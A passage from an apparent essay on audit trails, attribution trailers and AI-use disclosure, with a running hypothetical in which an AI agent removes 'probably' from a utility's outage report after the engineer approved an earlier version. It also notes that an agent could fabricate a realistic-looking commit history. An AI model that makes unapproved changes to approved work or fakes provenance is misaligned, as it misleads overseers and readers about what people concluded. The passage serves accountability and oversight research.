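+ The outage was caused by a failed valve.
```

The same comparison would contain the 400 rewordings, and a tired auditor could miss the deletion among them. Software could help by listing first any changes to numbers, names, negations and words such as "probably".

A comparison can't explain why the word disappeared, so the auditor also needs the instruction. If an employee told the agent to make the utility sound more certain, that employee shares the blame. If they asked only for better readability, the utility should look at the agent and the missing check. The auditor needs the model version too, because the utility may later learn that one version tends to remove expressions of doubt and want to recheck every report that version revised. The utility also has to store the output, because the same model can produce a different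 edit from the same instruction.

An auditor also needs to know who may approve a change. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (2026) discusses work under NQA-1, a nuclear quality standard that requires someone other than the originator to verify the work. The paper treats the person directing an agent as the author of the contribution, however much of the code the agent wrote. By that rule, if the engineer had requested the readability edit, a colleague would have to verify version 3, because the engineer would be checking their own work.

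### Trailers and the Linux kernel's rule

Software projects have more experience with such records than most publishers. Many use Git, a program that stores each saved version as a commit with a description. They put information about the commit in trailers, short tagged lines at the end of the description. If the utility kept its report in Git, the description of version 2 might look like this.

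```text
Correct the cause of the outage

Assisted-by: LLM
Signed-off-by: Utility Engineer <engineer@utility.example>
```

The "Signed-off-by" line comes from the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Contributors add it to certify the Developer Certificate of Origin, a statement that they have the right to submit the code. The kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents from adding the line. The person submitting the code must review everything AI generated, add their own line and take full responsibility.

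This is a good rule, but the Signed-off-by line is only text. If the agent made version 3 by amending version 2's commit instead of creating a new one, Git would keep the old commit message unless someone edited it. Version 3 would then carry the engineer's Signed-off-by line, although the engineer had never seen that version.

The Linux kernel's rule on declaring AI help changed repeatedly in 2026. *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (It's FOSS, 2026) reports that the rule arrived with Linux 7.0 and told contributors to add an "Assisted-by" trailer, which originally named the agent and its model version. In July, the kernel developer Christian Brauner (2026) shortened the trailer to "Assisted-by: LLM" in a patch titled *coding-assistants: simplify attribution*, arguing that model names advertised proprietary software and added little useful information.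 That is reasonable for a public notice, but an auditor tracing a faulty model would lose the most useful detail. Konstantin Ryabitsev (2026) replied to the patch with a suggestion to list the tasks instead, as in "LLM [design, codegen, tests]", which would at least help a reviewer decide where to look.

Other developers wanted to drop the trailer. Laurent Pinchart (2026), replying to *Documentation: remove the requirement for LLM attribution*, quotes Jeff Layton's objections that not everyone followed the rule and that it wasn't clear why the project wanted the information. By October, the kernel developer Sasha Levin was also proposing to remove it. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that many contributors didn't know about the requirement and others deliberately ignored it, so maintainers couldn't rely on the trailer. The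 documentation still required the trailer in September, but by November the section on attribution was gone.

Maintainers still want to know how contributors made a patch. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a critical blog post, quotes a report saying they would prefer this information in the cover letter, the message that introduces a set of patches. That suits reviewers, who read the cover letter before accepting the code, but it is less convenient for an auditor years later because the letter isn't part of the individual commits. The blog post also warns that if nobody can tell which code AI wrote, the kernel's licence will become unenforceable, since US copyright doesn't protect purely AI-generated material. This probably goes too far, because people still hold copyright in what they wrote, but better records would make it easier to prove which parts they wrote.

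### Which lines the agent wrote

A trailer applies to a whole commit, so it can't separate the agent's lines from the developer's. Newer formats record authorship by line. Agent Trace, an open format that the software company Cursor published in early 2026, links ranges of lines to the conversation that produced them and can record which model was used. It labels the contributor as human, AI, mixed or unknown. Like the label "AI-assisted", "mixed" wouldn't show who contributed what unless the linked conversation and earlier versions also survived.

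*Tracybot* (2026) introduces a tool that traces generated lines back to the prompts that produced them. The tool combines ordinary commits with file snapshots and Git notes (short texts attached to commits). It follows each line through its history and filters out the developer's own changes. If several prompts changed the same line, the tool shows the most recent first and keeps the others available.

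The tool also has to decide when a human edit makes a generated line count as human-written. It compares the old and new versions of each changed block using BLEU, a measure of how many short word sequences two texts share, and still attributes the block to the agent if the similarity exceeds 0.75. This prevents a developer from being credited with a function for renaming a variable. But small edits can matter as much in code as in the outage report. A developer who changes "greater than" to "at least" in a long block may fix or cause a serious fault, while the tool still attributes the block to the agent. If the tool applied the same threshold to text, it would still attribute a 60-word paragraph to the agent after an engineer inserted "probably".

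Like word counts, line-level formats don't show deletions, so an auditor still has to compare versions to see whether an agent has removed a safety check.

### What merging removes

A project can lose even a careful record of edits when it accepts a change. Many projects squash a pull request, combining its commits into one before adding it to the main history. If the utility squashed the three versions of the outage report, the main history would contain a single commit with the 949 published words. An auditor could not see that version 2 had included "probably" unless the utility had kept the original commits elsewhere.

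Trailers survive squashing only if a person or the software copies them into the new commit message. Notes are easier to lose because they are attached to the old commits, and Git doesn't normally send them when people exchange code. A project that wants to keep line-level records therefore has to transfer them deliberately and check that they still match the merged file.

A detailed history may not be authentic either. *The Ground Is Shifting* (2026) points out that an agent can create a series of commits with realistic timestamps, messages and changes. An auditor who saw ten small commits with timestamps spread over an afternoon might conclude that a person had worked through the problem step by step, when an agent had produced them all in a minute.

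### How much AI help projects declare

Most public records leave out AI help that probably occurred. About 10% of the 18,533 non-merge commits in Linux 7.3 up to its seventh test release had an Assisted-by trailer, according to Linuxiac, but developers believe AI use is much more common. *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (2026) reports that the median share of 2026 pull requests with declared AI use was 4.56% among eight mainstream scientific Python projects and 0.43% among 11 quantum computing projects.

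All eight mainstream projects asked contributors to declare AI use, but only three of the quantum projects did. The difference between the two groups may therefore reflect their rules more than the amount of AI used. One conscientious person can also distort the figures. In one project, half of the commits in 2026 declared AI, but a single maintainer made 1,107 of those 1,145 commits.

Whether a commit history shows AI use can depend as much on the tool as on the person. Khosravani and Mockus attribute more than 1.1 million commits to the version of GitHub Copilot that works as an agent, but they found Copilot as a whole nearly invisible in commit histories because developers commit its suggestions under their own names. Students seem to prefer mentioning AI in ordinary sentences. *Visible Adoption, Untracked Contribution* (2026) found no agent trailers in the repositories of three cohorts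 of a prototyping course, even though some students wrote that AI had helped.

Projects disagree on whether to keep this information. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) examined the instruction files that projects write for agents. Of those with rules for commit messages, 7.4% prohibited crediting AI and 3.5% required it. For pull requests, by contrast, nearly 6% required disclosure and 1.9% prohibited it. A missing trailer may therefore mean that the agent followed the project's instructions.

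Projects that ask for disclosure rarely ask for enough to support an audit. In *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026), 131 repositories (46.6%) gave no guidance on disclosure. Among the rest, 56 asked for a description of how the contributor had used AI, 40 for the name of the agent and 16 for the extent of its use. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026) describes one project's three-level scale. Code is "fully AI-generated" if AI wrote it and the contributor checked it, "mostly AI-generated" if the contributor significantly changed an AI draft, and "mostly human-written" if the contributor led. Version 2 of the outage report would be mostly AI-generated. Version 3 has no obvious place on the scale, because nobody checked the agent's last changes.

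### Detecting undeclared work

These gaps would matter less if projects could reliably detect AI work afterwards. *AgenTag* (2026) reports an F1 score of 0.85 for recognising undisclosed AI authorship from the text of pull requests. But for individual commits, *Agent or Human?* (2026) found that when agent commits were as rare as they were in practice, only about a third of the commits the best detector flagged came from agents.

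The studies examined different material, but the rarity of agent commits probably explains part of the gap. Suppose agents made 5 of 100 commits, and a detector catches 85% of the agent commits but wrongly flags 10% of the human ones. It would flag about 4 agent commits and 9 or 10 human ones, so roughly two in three flags would be wrong.

Detection also depended mainly on the length of the commit message. The typical Claude Code message had 73 words, while the typical recent human message had 10. An agent could avoid suspicion by writing shorter messages. *Agent or Human?* therefore recommends that projects require a trailer and have software check for it when contributors submit code. This check can confirm that the trailer is present, but not that it is accurate.

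Researchers who use declarations as their evidence face the same uncertainty. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) screened 200 pull requests that AIDev, a widely used dataset, classed as human, and found that nine explicitly credited AI. AgenTag puts the share of such pull requests in AIDev at at least 5%. Both figures are minimums, because neither method can find AI help that a developer used privately and never mentioned.

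### Electronic records in drug development

The United States has regulated electronic records in drug development since 1997. The main regulation, 21 CFR Part 11, applies to records that companies keep or submit under Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules. It requires secure, time-stamped, computer-generated audit trails that log each time someone creates, changes or deletes a record. A change must not obscure the earlier entry, and the company must keep the trail for at least as long as the record.

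Part 11 also requires an electronic signature to show the signer's name, the time and the meaning of the signature, such as review, approval or authorship. The company must link each signature to its record so that nobody can easily move it to another record.

If the outage report were such a record, the engineer's signature would be attached to version 2 and labeled as approval. The agent's deletion of "probably" would appear as a later, unsigned change, with the old sentence still readable. An auditor could find the problem without relying on anyone's memory.

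Part 11 is an imperfect match because it covers the actions of human operators. It doesn't require companies to keep prompts or model versions, or to give a reason for each change, although the FDA's separate rules for laboratory studies do require reasons. It is also less strict in practice than as written, since the FDA announced in 2003 that it would use discretion in enforcing the audit-trail requirement. Still, the rules show that organisations can keep trails of this kind for decades. A utility could adopt the main features and add two fields for the agent's instruction and model.

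### Cost, tampering and surveillance

A 950-word report takes up about 6 kilobytes, so even a hundred versions would need less than a megabyte. Full logs of an agent's sessions are much larger because they can include every document it read and every program it ran. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* recommends keeping recent logs in full and storing compressed or simplified versions of older ones. Lossless compression is fairly harmless, but simplifying a log can destroy evidence. When the researchers had AI summarise session logs for human readers, the summaries abbreviated or obscured how the agent had made its decisions. The utility could use summaries to find the relevant session, but it should keep the original logs for as long as someone might dispute the report.

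The larger burden is on people's time. An auditor can't read every session, and an engineer who had to explain every small edit would soon stop writing useful explanations. It is better to record versions, instructions and times automatically and ask people only for approvals and the reasons behind important changes. A report on the cause of an outage warrants more of this effort than an invitation to the utility's open day does.

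A record is also of little use if the agent, or an employee with something to hide, can rewrite it. The utility should store the log in a separate system that the agent can add to but not alter, and use that system's clock to timestamp entries. Signed manifests can make later changes to the record detectable, but they can't reveal an instruction that someone gave by telephone and never logged.

The most serious objection to detailed records is that managers could use them for surveillance. From the same log that records who approved version 2, managers could also see how long each engineer took and how often they overruled the agent. If managers ranked engineers by speed, the engineers would have a reason to approve drafts quickly, which would weaken the check that the log is supposed to document. If the utility used an AI system to evaluate its staff from these logs, that system could be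 high-risk under Annex III of the AI Act, which covers monitoring and evaluating workers.

None of the audit questions requires keystrokes, screen recordings or the engineer's private notes. The utility could store only saved versions, instructions to the agent and formal approvals, and open the log only to investigate an error or a complaint. It should keep the log out of performance reviews and tell the engineers so in advance. This limited log would not show, for example, whether the engineer had hesitated over the valve, but it would show that the engineer approved "probably caused" and that the utility published something else.

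## How disclosure changes trust in a text and its author

Few residents will ever see the utility's audit log. Most will see at most a short label on the outage report, and the utility may fear that the label will make them trust the report less. Experiments suggest this fear is often justified, but their results differ on how much disclosure reduces trust and whether adding that AI did only a little helps.

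### The cost of admitting AI use

Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less*, ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people, including students, legal analysts, hiring managers and investors. People consistently trusted someone less after that person disclosed using AI. Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, reports that in these experiments students trusted a professor 16% less on learning that the professor used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less if their advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less.

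Trust still fell when the researchers used gentler wording, such as that AI had only proofread the work or that a person had reviewed its output. This is a problem for any disclosure rule that covers minor help, because someone who used AI to catch typos may be trusted less for saying so. But Ober doesn't report how far trust fell in the proofreading case, so the result doesn't show that people penalise proofreading as heavily as full generation.

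In a later paper, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, Schilke and Reimann (2026) try to explain the penalty. They argue that people still expect others to do their own work, so AI use strikes them as unusual. This makes them look more closely and start to doubt the person's commitment and sincerity. To test this, Schilke and Reimann asked 94 people to imagine working at a warehouse and read a letter in which the managing director dismissed a colleague. Half learned that the director had drafted it with ChatGPT. They gave the director an average trust rating of 2.38, compared with 2.81 from the others, and the answers fitted the proposed sequence.

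The drop in trust is better established than the sequence leading to it, because the experiment varied only the disclosure and measured everything else. A dismissal letter is also one of the worst things to have AI write. Residents probably care much less whether a utility's message about a valve is sincere.

Colleagues can think less of an author for using AI even when they can see the work themselves. In *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025) had engineers at a large technology company review the same piece of code. According to Machine Learning Times, 1,026 engineers took part. Those who believed the code's author had used AI rated the author's competence 9% lower on average.

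The penalty was larger for women and older workers. LeadDev, a publication for software managers, reports a penalty of 6% for men and 13% for women. Men who didn't use AI rated women who did 26% lower. This suggests that a good part of the penalty comes from people who haven't adopted AI, at least when they are judging women.

Çıtak (2025), in *Fear of judgment deters women from AI tools*, reports that use of one company's own AI coding assistant remained low and uneven among its 28,698 engineers throughout 2024, even though the company had installed it on every work device and promoted it to all staff. Fear of looking incompetent is a plausible reason, but an experiment on code review can't show why people didn't use the assistant.

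### Telling readers how much AI did

A label that states how much AI helped should be fairer than a yes-or-no label if people distinguish between a little AI help and a lot. Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* with 261 readers in Japan, using texts that ranged from an apology letter to a news report on a natural disaster.

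Readers first rated the author of each text. The researchers then told them that AI had generated or edited a certain percentage of it, from 0% to 100%, and highlighted those sentences. The readers then rated the author again. The percentages were made up. GPT-4o had written all the texts, and the researchers highlighted sentences at random, so the writing couldn't explain any link between the percentage and the ratings.

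As the stated percentage of AI help rose, readers rated the author as less trustworthy, caring, competent and likable. Readers made allowances for small amounts. Of the 183 comments that called the AI help appropriate or said it made no difference, 125 concerned texts with a stated share below 50%. Letters and other personal messages lost more trust than descriptive texts, and one reader doubted the sincerity of an apology letter even though AI had supposedly produced only 10% of it.

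The descriptive texts, which included the disaster report, are the most similar to the outage report. Of the 83 negative comments on them, 39 were about the author's credibility or expertise. One reader, told that AI had produced 80% of a text, found the author hard to trust because it was unclear whether the author had verified the information. A percentage can't show whether the author did, so for the outage report, telling such a reader which version the engineer checked would be more useful.

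These results also suggest that the utility would lose less trust if it chose a counting method that made AI's share look small. The size of the effect is uncertain because readers who answer the same questions before and after a disclosure may feel they should change their answers. The highlighting also ignored how important each sentence was, so a reader could have seen AI credited with the main point or with a passing remark.

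Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins (2026), in *The AI penalty and disclosure paradox*, described AI's part in words instead. In their experiment, 547 people read either a work email or a social media post in which someone called JT argued for remote work. They then learned that JT had written it alone, that JT had used an AI tool to help "refine and present their thoughts", or that the tool had written it without JT's help or oversight. The table shows how much they trusted JT on a scale from 1 to 7.

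| Who wrote the text | Work email | Social media post |
|---|---|---|
| JT alone | 5.53 | 5.59 |
| JT with AI help | 5.38 | 4.80 |
| AI alone | 4.11 | 4.15 |

In the email, AI help lowered trust in JT so little that the difference could easily be due to chance, while full generation lowered it a great deal. In the social media post, even help lowered trust noticeably. So people don't always treat minor help like full generation, at least when the wording makes clear that the ideas came from a person. The utility couldn't honestly use that wording for version 3, because the agent wrote the first draft and later changed what the engineer had concluded.

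The same people rated disclosure of AI help as important, at 5.40 out of 7. Asked how a disclosure would affect their view of a text, they answered 4.17 on average, where 4 meant no effect. But their ratings of JT showed a clear penalty in three of the four comparisons with unaided writing. Readers may therefore underestimate how much a disclosure will influence them, and a utility that relied only on a survey of residents could be surprised by how they react to its label.

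### A line, a paragraph or a timeline

Readers often ask for more detail about AI use, but a detailed disclosure may reduce trust more than a short label does. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) gave people short news articles that ChatGPT had either lightly edited or largely written. Everyone first read unlabelled articles. One group then read articles with a one-line disclosure, and the other read articles with a paragraph listing AI's tasks, confirming that a human editor had reviewed the text and giving an address for reporting errors. The results cover 34 people.

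| | No disclosure | One line | Paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the article, out of 15 | 10.26 | 10.43 | 9.94 |
| Sources checked per article | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Willing to subscribe | 50% | 44% | 28% |

The paragraph-long disclosure lowered trust only in lifestyle articles. Trust in political articles was almost the same with or without a disclosure. Both kinds of disclosure led readers to check sources more often, even though checking used up tokens that they believed were limited. A publisher might welcome the extra checking, but many participants said they checked a source because the topic interested them, not because they distrusted the article.

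The length of the disclosure may not have caused the drop in trust. For lightly edited articles, the one-line disclosure mentioned only an extra layer of editing, whereas the paragraph-long one mentioned structuring, language refinement and suggestions for fact-checking. Readers of the longer disclosure may have trusted the article less because they learned that AI had done more. The groups were also small, with fewer than 20 people each.

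Even so, 22 of the 34 preferred the paragraph. Most of those who preferred the single line suggested a compromise, a short label that readers could open for more detail. This would suit the outage report, because most residents could stop at the label, while a journalist could open it to learn that the agent had changed the text after the engineer approved it. Under the EU's rule, though, the label itself has to be visible without a click.

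Visual disclosures can also mislead readers. *More Human or More AI?* (Kusters, Prajod and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of showing how journalists and AI had shared the work on an article: a text, a chatbot that answered questions, a timeline arranged by role and a timeline arranged by task. The 32 participants learned least about the collaboration from the text and most from the chatbot. The role-based timeline made AI's part look larger in articles written mainly by people, while the task-based timeline drew attention to the human part in articles written mainly by AI. A utility that turned the three versions of the outage report into a timeline could therefore mislead readers even if every entry were accurate.

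### Small and null effects

Other experiments found much smaller effects. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content but has limited broader effects*, surveyed a random sample of 3,861 British adults in mid-2024. Everyone read an article about universal basic income, a regular payment to every citizen, and half saw a label at the end stating that ChatGPT had generated it.

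The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale, or about 4% of the range. It also slightly reduced interest in the policy, but had no detectable effect on support for it or on concern about online misinformation. If residents reacted similarly, a label on the outage report would make them a little more doubtful of what it says about the valve without turning them against the utility's repair plans.

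Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, found that who was credited with a story had no reliable effect on how much people enjoyed it. Each participant read one of two stories of about 200 words, both written by Claude. The story was credited to a human author, to Claude or to no one. The 254 people in the final sample gave average ratings of 4.72 out of 7 with the human author, 4.52 with Claude and 4.37 with no author.

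The label changed how long people thought the story had taken to write. They estimated 148 minutes when it was attributed to a human author and 6 when it was attributed to Claude. People who imagined more work tended to enjoy the story more, but this wasn't enough to produce a clear difference in enjoyment between the labels.

These two experiments disagree less than their conclusions suggest. In the fiction experiment, the gap between the human and AI labels was 0.20 points, or about 3% of the seven-point scale's range, close to the 4% that Wang and colleagues found. Wang and colleagues had 15 times as many participants, so they could tell a small effect from chance. Judging by the averages and spreads reported for the fiction experiment, the true difference there could be anything from about 0.2 points in Claude's favour to about 0.6 points against.

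*The authenticity penalty* (2026), a much larger project on creative writing, reports on 16 experiments with more than 27,000 people. Readers valued the same writing less if they believed AI had contributed, even alongside a human. This suggests a real penalty. The short-fiction result is therefore weak evidence against one, though it is reasonable evidence that the penalty isn't large for very short stories.

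A label that lowers trust can be useful if it makes people doubt unreliable texts more than reliable ones. But in two experiments with over 4,000 people, described in UVA Darden's *AI disclosure dilemma*, the label "AI-generated" lowered trust in news stories by 7 to 14 percentage points whether the stories were true or false. Such a label would probably lower trust in version 2 of the outage report about as much as in version 3, although only version 3 misstates what the engineer concluded.

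### Why the results differ

The findings disagree partly because people were judging different things. Schilke and Reimann asked about trust in a person, while Wang and colleagues asked about the accuracy of an article. Someone can think less of a professor for leaving the grading to AI and still believe the grades are right. The type of text also matters because people look for sincerity in an apology but mainly for facts in an outage report.

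Wording also affects how much AI involvement readers imagine. Sahebi and colleagues cite an experiment by Altay and Gilardi in which people doubted headlines labelled "AI-generated" because they assumed no human had overseen them. An engineer worked on the outage report, but many residents wouldn't know that from the label alone. Mentioning the engineer should help, but probably wouldn't prevent all loss of trust, since Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell even when the disclosure mentioned human review.

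Comparing disclosed AI use with work certified as human may exaggerate how much disclosure lowers trust. Sahebi and colleagues told one group explicitly that JT had used no AI. Such an assurance can raise an author's standing, as it did for some of Nakano and colleagues' readers when they learned that AI had written 0% of a text. An engineer who decides not to disclose would instead publish the report with no statement. In the fiction experiment, the stories with no named author scored lowest, though not reliably.

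The average penalty in a study also depends partly on who takes part. In the fiction experiment, people with a low opinion of AI were less willing to recommend a story labelled as Claude's, while people with a high opinion showed no such preference. Nakano and colleagues found smaller losses among readers who knew more about AI.

Many people don't notice labels. Todasco and Cesare excluded 43 of their 300 recruits who couldn't correctly recall the stated author, and Prajod and colleagues excluded 6 of 40 who had missed or skipped a disclosure. These exclusions make sense for measuring how a label affects people who read it, but the average effect is likely to be smaller on a real website, where the audience includes inattentive readers.

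### Honest authors with a reason to stay silent

Even a modest penalty can discourage authors from disclosing AI use, because they can usually avoid the penalty by concealing it. The main risk of concealment is exposure, and Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell furthest when someone else revealed the AI use.

For an author who cares only about being trusted, silence is the better choice whenever *p* × *E* is less than *D*, where *D* is the trust lost by disclosing AI use, *E* is the trust lost if undisclosed use is exposed, and *p* is the chance of exposure. If disclosure lowers trust by 16 points and exposure lowers it by 30, a figure chosen only for illustration, silence is better as long as the chance of exposure is below 53%.

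If someone doesn't disclose that an AI tool corrected a few commas, the chance of being found out is close to zero. The chance is higher for someone who published an agent's entire draft, because detectors are better at recognising generated text and colleagues may know how the work was done. If a rule requires the same label for both, the person who used AI less has more reason to ignore it.

Nondisclosure can make the label less accurate. Suppose a very low threshold requires labels on 100 texts, of which AI lightly edited 80 and wrote 20. If every author complies, one labelled text in five is AI-written. If 60 of the 80 light users don't disclose, only 40 labelled texts remain, and half of them are AI-written. Readers would then be right to treat the label as a sign of heavy AI use. Light users who still disclosed would lose more trust as a result, and more of them would stop disclosing.

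The argument is strongest if people penalise minor help as much as full generation, but the evidence is mixed. The proofreading result shows some penalty for minor help, but readers in Nakano and colleagues' study and the people who read JT's email clearly distinguished between degrees of help. A label that describes what AI did should therefore weaken the incentive to hide minor help. How much this incentive affects behaviour is also uncertain, since many writers who don't disclose consider AI too ordinary to mention.

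Stricter enforcement would make undisclosed AI use more likely to be exposed. Schilke and Reimann suggest that a mandatory disclosure policy could work if organisations enforce it rigorously with tools such as AI detectors. But detectors are unreliable on lightly polished text, so enforcement would be weakest for minor AI help and could lead to false accusations against honest people.

People may also change the work itself if they expect a label. Rhine-Main Universities' *When Transparency Changes Creativity* describes an experiment in which participants who expected their AI use to be disclosed made images that others rated as more novel but less attractive. The effect was small, and when participants expected a jury of experts, it could have been due to chance. A writer might likewise make a clear public notice more eccentric just to prove that a person had worked on it.

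### Whether the penalty will fade

A defender of low thresholds can reply that this loss of trust is temporary. People once had to get used to spelling checkers, and few now think less of a colleague for using one. Schilke and Reimann's explanation supports this reply. If distrust begins because AI use seems unusual, it should weaken as AI use becomes routine, even among people who would object for other reasons if they thought about it.

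Before showing participants the article, Wang and colleagues told half of them what generative AI was and that news media had started using it. They expected this explanation to make the AI label more damaging, but it did the opposite. The results imply that the label lowered perceived accuracy by roughly 0.24 points without the explanation and by only 0.08 with it. Some of the penalty may have been surprise, since about half of those asked in mid-2024 had heard little or nothing about generative AI.

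The code reviewers fit this pattern too, since men who didn't use AI were especially harsh on women who did. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* found no disclosure bias among professionals, nearly all of whom used AI to generate code.

Familiarity with AI doesn't always remove the loss of trust that follows disclosure. In Schilke and Reimann's experiments, even people who knew AI well and regularly used it trusted others less for disclosing that they had used it, and a positive view of technology reduced the effect only slightly. People who like AI are more likely to use it, so a smaller loss of trust among users doesn't prove that using AI made them more tolerant.

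The penalty may also fade for some texts and not others. AI polishing of an outage report could become normal within a few years, but an apology is supposed to show that the writer made an effort, and wider use of AI wouldn't change that. The best test would be to repeat an experiment over several years. Wang and colleagues' experiment would be a good candidate because they published the article and the label, and drew a random sample of the British public when its awareness of generative AI was still low.

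## How labels change overseers' scrutiny of agent work

A label that makes residents trust the outage report a little less might still be useful inside the utility. An overseer who knows that an agent changed the text last may read it more carefully and notice the missing "probably" before the utility publishes the report.

Experiments on labels and oversight have measured how overseers rate the work, how much attention they give it, or how many of its faults they find. Only the number of faults found can show that a label improves oversight. An overseer who saw version 3 with an AI label could rate it three out of five instead of four, spend six minutes on it instead of four, and still approve the wrong statement about the valve. A fair test also has to count false alarms, because an overseer who objected to every sentence would catch every fault without being useful.

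People's opinion of a piece of work can be a poor guide to its faults. Huang (2026), in *More Code, Less Reuse*, compared agents' pull requests with people's and found that the agents more often wrote new code where they could have reused existing code. Reviewers still responded to the agents' work in more neutral or positive terms. Their tone didn't reflect this weakness, though a friendly comment doesn't mean that a reviewer approved the pull request.

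A label may also change people's opinions without much changing their behaviour. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested three labels on 2,610 people who received advice from an AI system that tended to tell users what they wanted to hear. A basic AI disclosure changed none of the opinions measured. Explicit warnings about this tendency lowered trust in the system but had little effect on how far people followed its advice.

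### Longer looks at labelled code

The most detailed evidence on attention comes from *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026), an eye-tracking experiment at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden. The researchers asked 32 software practitioners from 20 organisations to review four short Python files, with up to ten minutes for each. People had written all the code before ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot existed, but the researchers falsely labelled one or two passages in two of the files as AI-generated. They rotated the labels, so some participants saw a passage labelled and others saw it unlabelled.

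The eye tracker recorded fixations, when the eye rests on one point for more than a fifth of a second, and saccades, the jumps between fixations. Total fixation time measures how long someone spends on a passage. Short jumps suggest line-by-line reading, while long ones suggest skimming.

Participants looked at labelled passages for longer. A six-line passage that normally took about 15 seconds took 5 seconds more with the label, an increase of a third. For a more complex passage of 25 lines, the increase was 15 seconds, or 60%. The label made no meaningful difference for very short passages. Many participants said they had reviewed the labelled code more thoroughly, but the length of their eye jumps didn't change, so they weren't scanning it more closely.

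The experiment can't show whether the extra time helped. The researchers planted faults in the files, such as wrong variables, but they told participants they wouldn't assess performance, and they didn't count how many faults each person found. They cite work by Chandrika and colleagues, in which reviewers who looked longer at faulty code tended to find more faults. This makes a benefit plausible, but people may also look longer at a line because they already noticed something wrong with it.

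It is also unclear which part of the label drew people's attention. The label highlighted the passage and gave the name of a fictional AI tool, the time and the prompt. A highlighted passage labelled "written by a colleague" might have held people's attention almost as long.

The interviews suggest that a label can change what overseers look for. Twenty participants said they applied the same criteria to all the code, and 12 said they didn't. Those who trusted AI expected its logic to be sound and looked for problems of style and consistency, while those who distrusted it concentrated on the logic. An engineer who trusts AI might correct the tone of version 3 of the outage report and never question the stated cause.

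### Ratings and comments at Microsoft

*Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* reports a much larger experiment, with professionals who nearly all used AI. In October and November 2025, 447 Microsoft engineers completed 1,788 reviews of four pieces of code. A sentence in each piece's description stated either that AI had assisted with the code or that no AI had been used. The researchers also varied the invented author's title between Level 1, the most junior, and Principal.

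The AI sentence had no detectable effect on ratings of the code or its author, or on the number of comments reviewers left. The estimate for the author's competence was precise enough to rule out a penalty as large as the one Gai and colleagues found at a large Chinese technology company. Engineers did, however, rate the same code as less readable and less secure when a junior author had supposedly written it, though they didn't leave more comments on it.

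The result for the AI label is weaker than the sample size suggests, because the researchers didn't check whether each participant had noticed the label. Among reviews with written feedback, 28 of 238 mentioned AI when the label was present, and 7 of 236 did when it was absent. Some people noticed it, but nobody knows how many. The label was a sentence in a description, which is much easier to miss than the highlighted block in the Chalmers experiment.

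The number of comments doesn't show how many faults people found, either. Three of the four pieces of code contained planted bugs, but the published results give only the number of comments, which may be about a bug or a variable's name. Some participants left no comments even on code with bugs, so partway through the experiment the researchers began to require at least one, which an engineer could write without finding any faults.

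The two experiments' results are compatible, because one measured eye movements and the other measured opinions and comments. A label could make people look longer without changing their judgement.

### Machine-labelled patches before language models

In 2020, before language models became common programming tools, Huang, Leach and colleagues published a brain-imaging experiment in which software engineers rejected patches (small changes to a program) more often when a label attributed them to a machine. The engineers admitted to a bias against machines about three times as strong as their gender bias. The label described a bot that worked alone, whereas the Microsoft label described a person who had used AI as a tool. Version 3 of the outage report falls between these cases because an engineer worked on the text but the agent made the last changes alone.

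In another eye-tracking experiment from 2020, Bertram and colleagues found that reviewers of patches labelled as machine-generated shifted their gaze from the code to its tests, small programs that check whether the code works. As at Chalmers, the length of their eye movements didn't change. Turning to the tests is sensible if they are good, but reviewers could miss a fault that no test covers. An overseer of the outage report has no tests, and the nearest equivalent would be the inspection records for the valve.

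### Experiments that count errors

Studies in medicine, recruitment and translation come closer to measuring how many faults people find. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave 138 radiologists and 127 other physicians eight chest X-rays, each with a suggested diagnosis. Human experts wrote all the suggestions, but some physicians were told that an AI system had produced them and others that an experienced radiologist had. Two of the eight suggestions were wrong, and accepting one of those amounted to missing a fault.

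Radiologists thought less of advice when they believed it came from AI, but wrong advice made their diagnoses much less accurate whichever label it carried. About 28% of the radiologists rejected both wrong suggestions, and a similar share accepted both. Among the other physicians, 17% rejected both and 42% accepted both. There was no sign that thinking less of AI advice led physicians to catch more of its errors, though the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect of the label.

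A follow-up with the same materials, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, found that physicians diagnosed more accurately when the advice was labeled as coming from AI. All the advice was correct, so the label may have improved accuracy by making physicians more willing to follow it, which would be harmful if the advice were wrong.

In *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice*, 370 students assessed résumés with the help of advice. Their performance rate was 70.4% when the advice was labeled as human and 67.4% when it was labeled as AI. The order reversed in a second experiment, at 67.0% for the human label and 68.1% for the AI label. Wrong advice lowered performance by about 15 percentage points in both experiments, so the correctness of the advice mattered much more than its label.

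Translators who correct a draft do work similar to an engineer's when editing a report. In *Does the perceived source of a translation (NMT vs. HT) impact student revision quality*, Li and Daems (2025) gave 16 translation students one text translated by a machine and another by a person. Each translation contained eight errors. The students didn't know where the translations came from, so they guessed before correcting them. A score of 1 would mean a student fixed every error and introduced none.

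| Text | Students who thought a person had translated it | Students who thought a machine had translated it |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-translated news | 0.29 (1 student) | 0.20 (7 students) |
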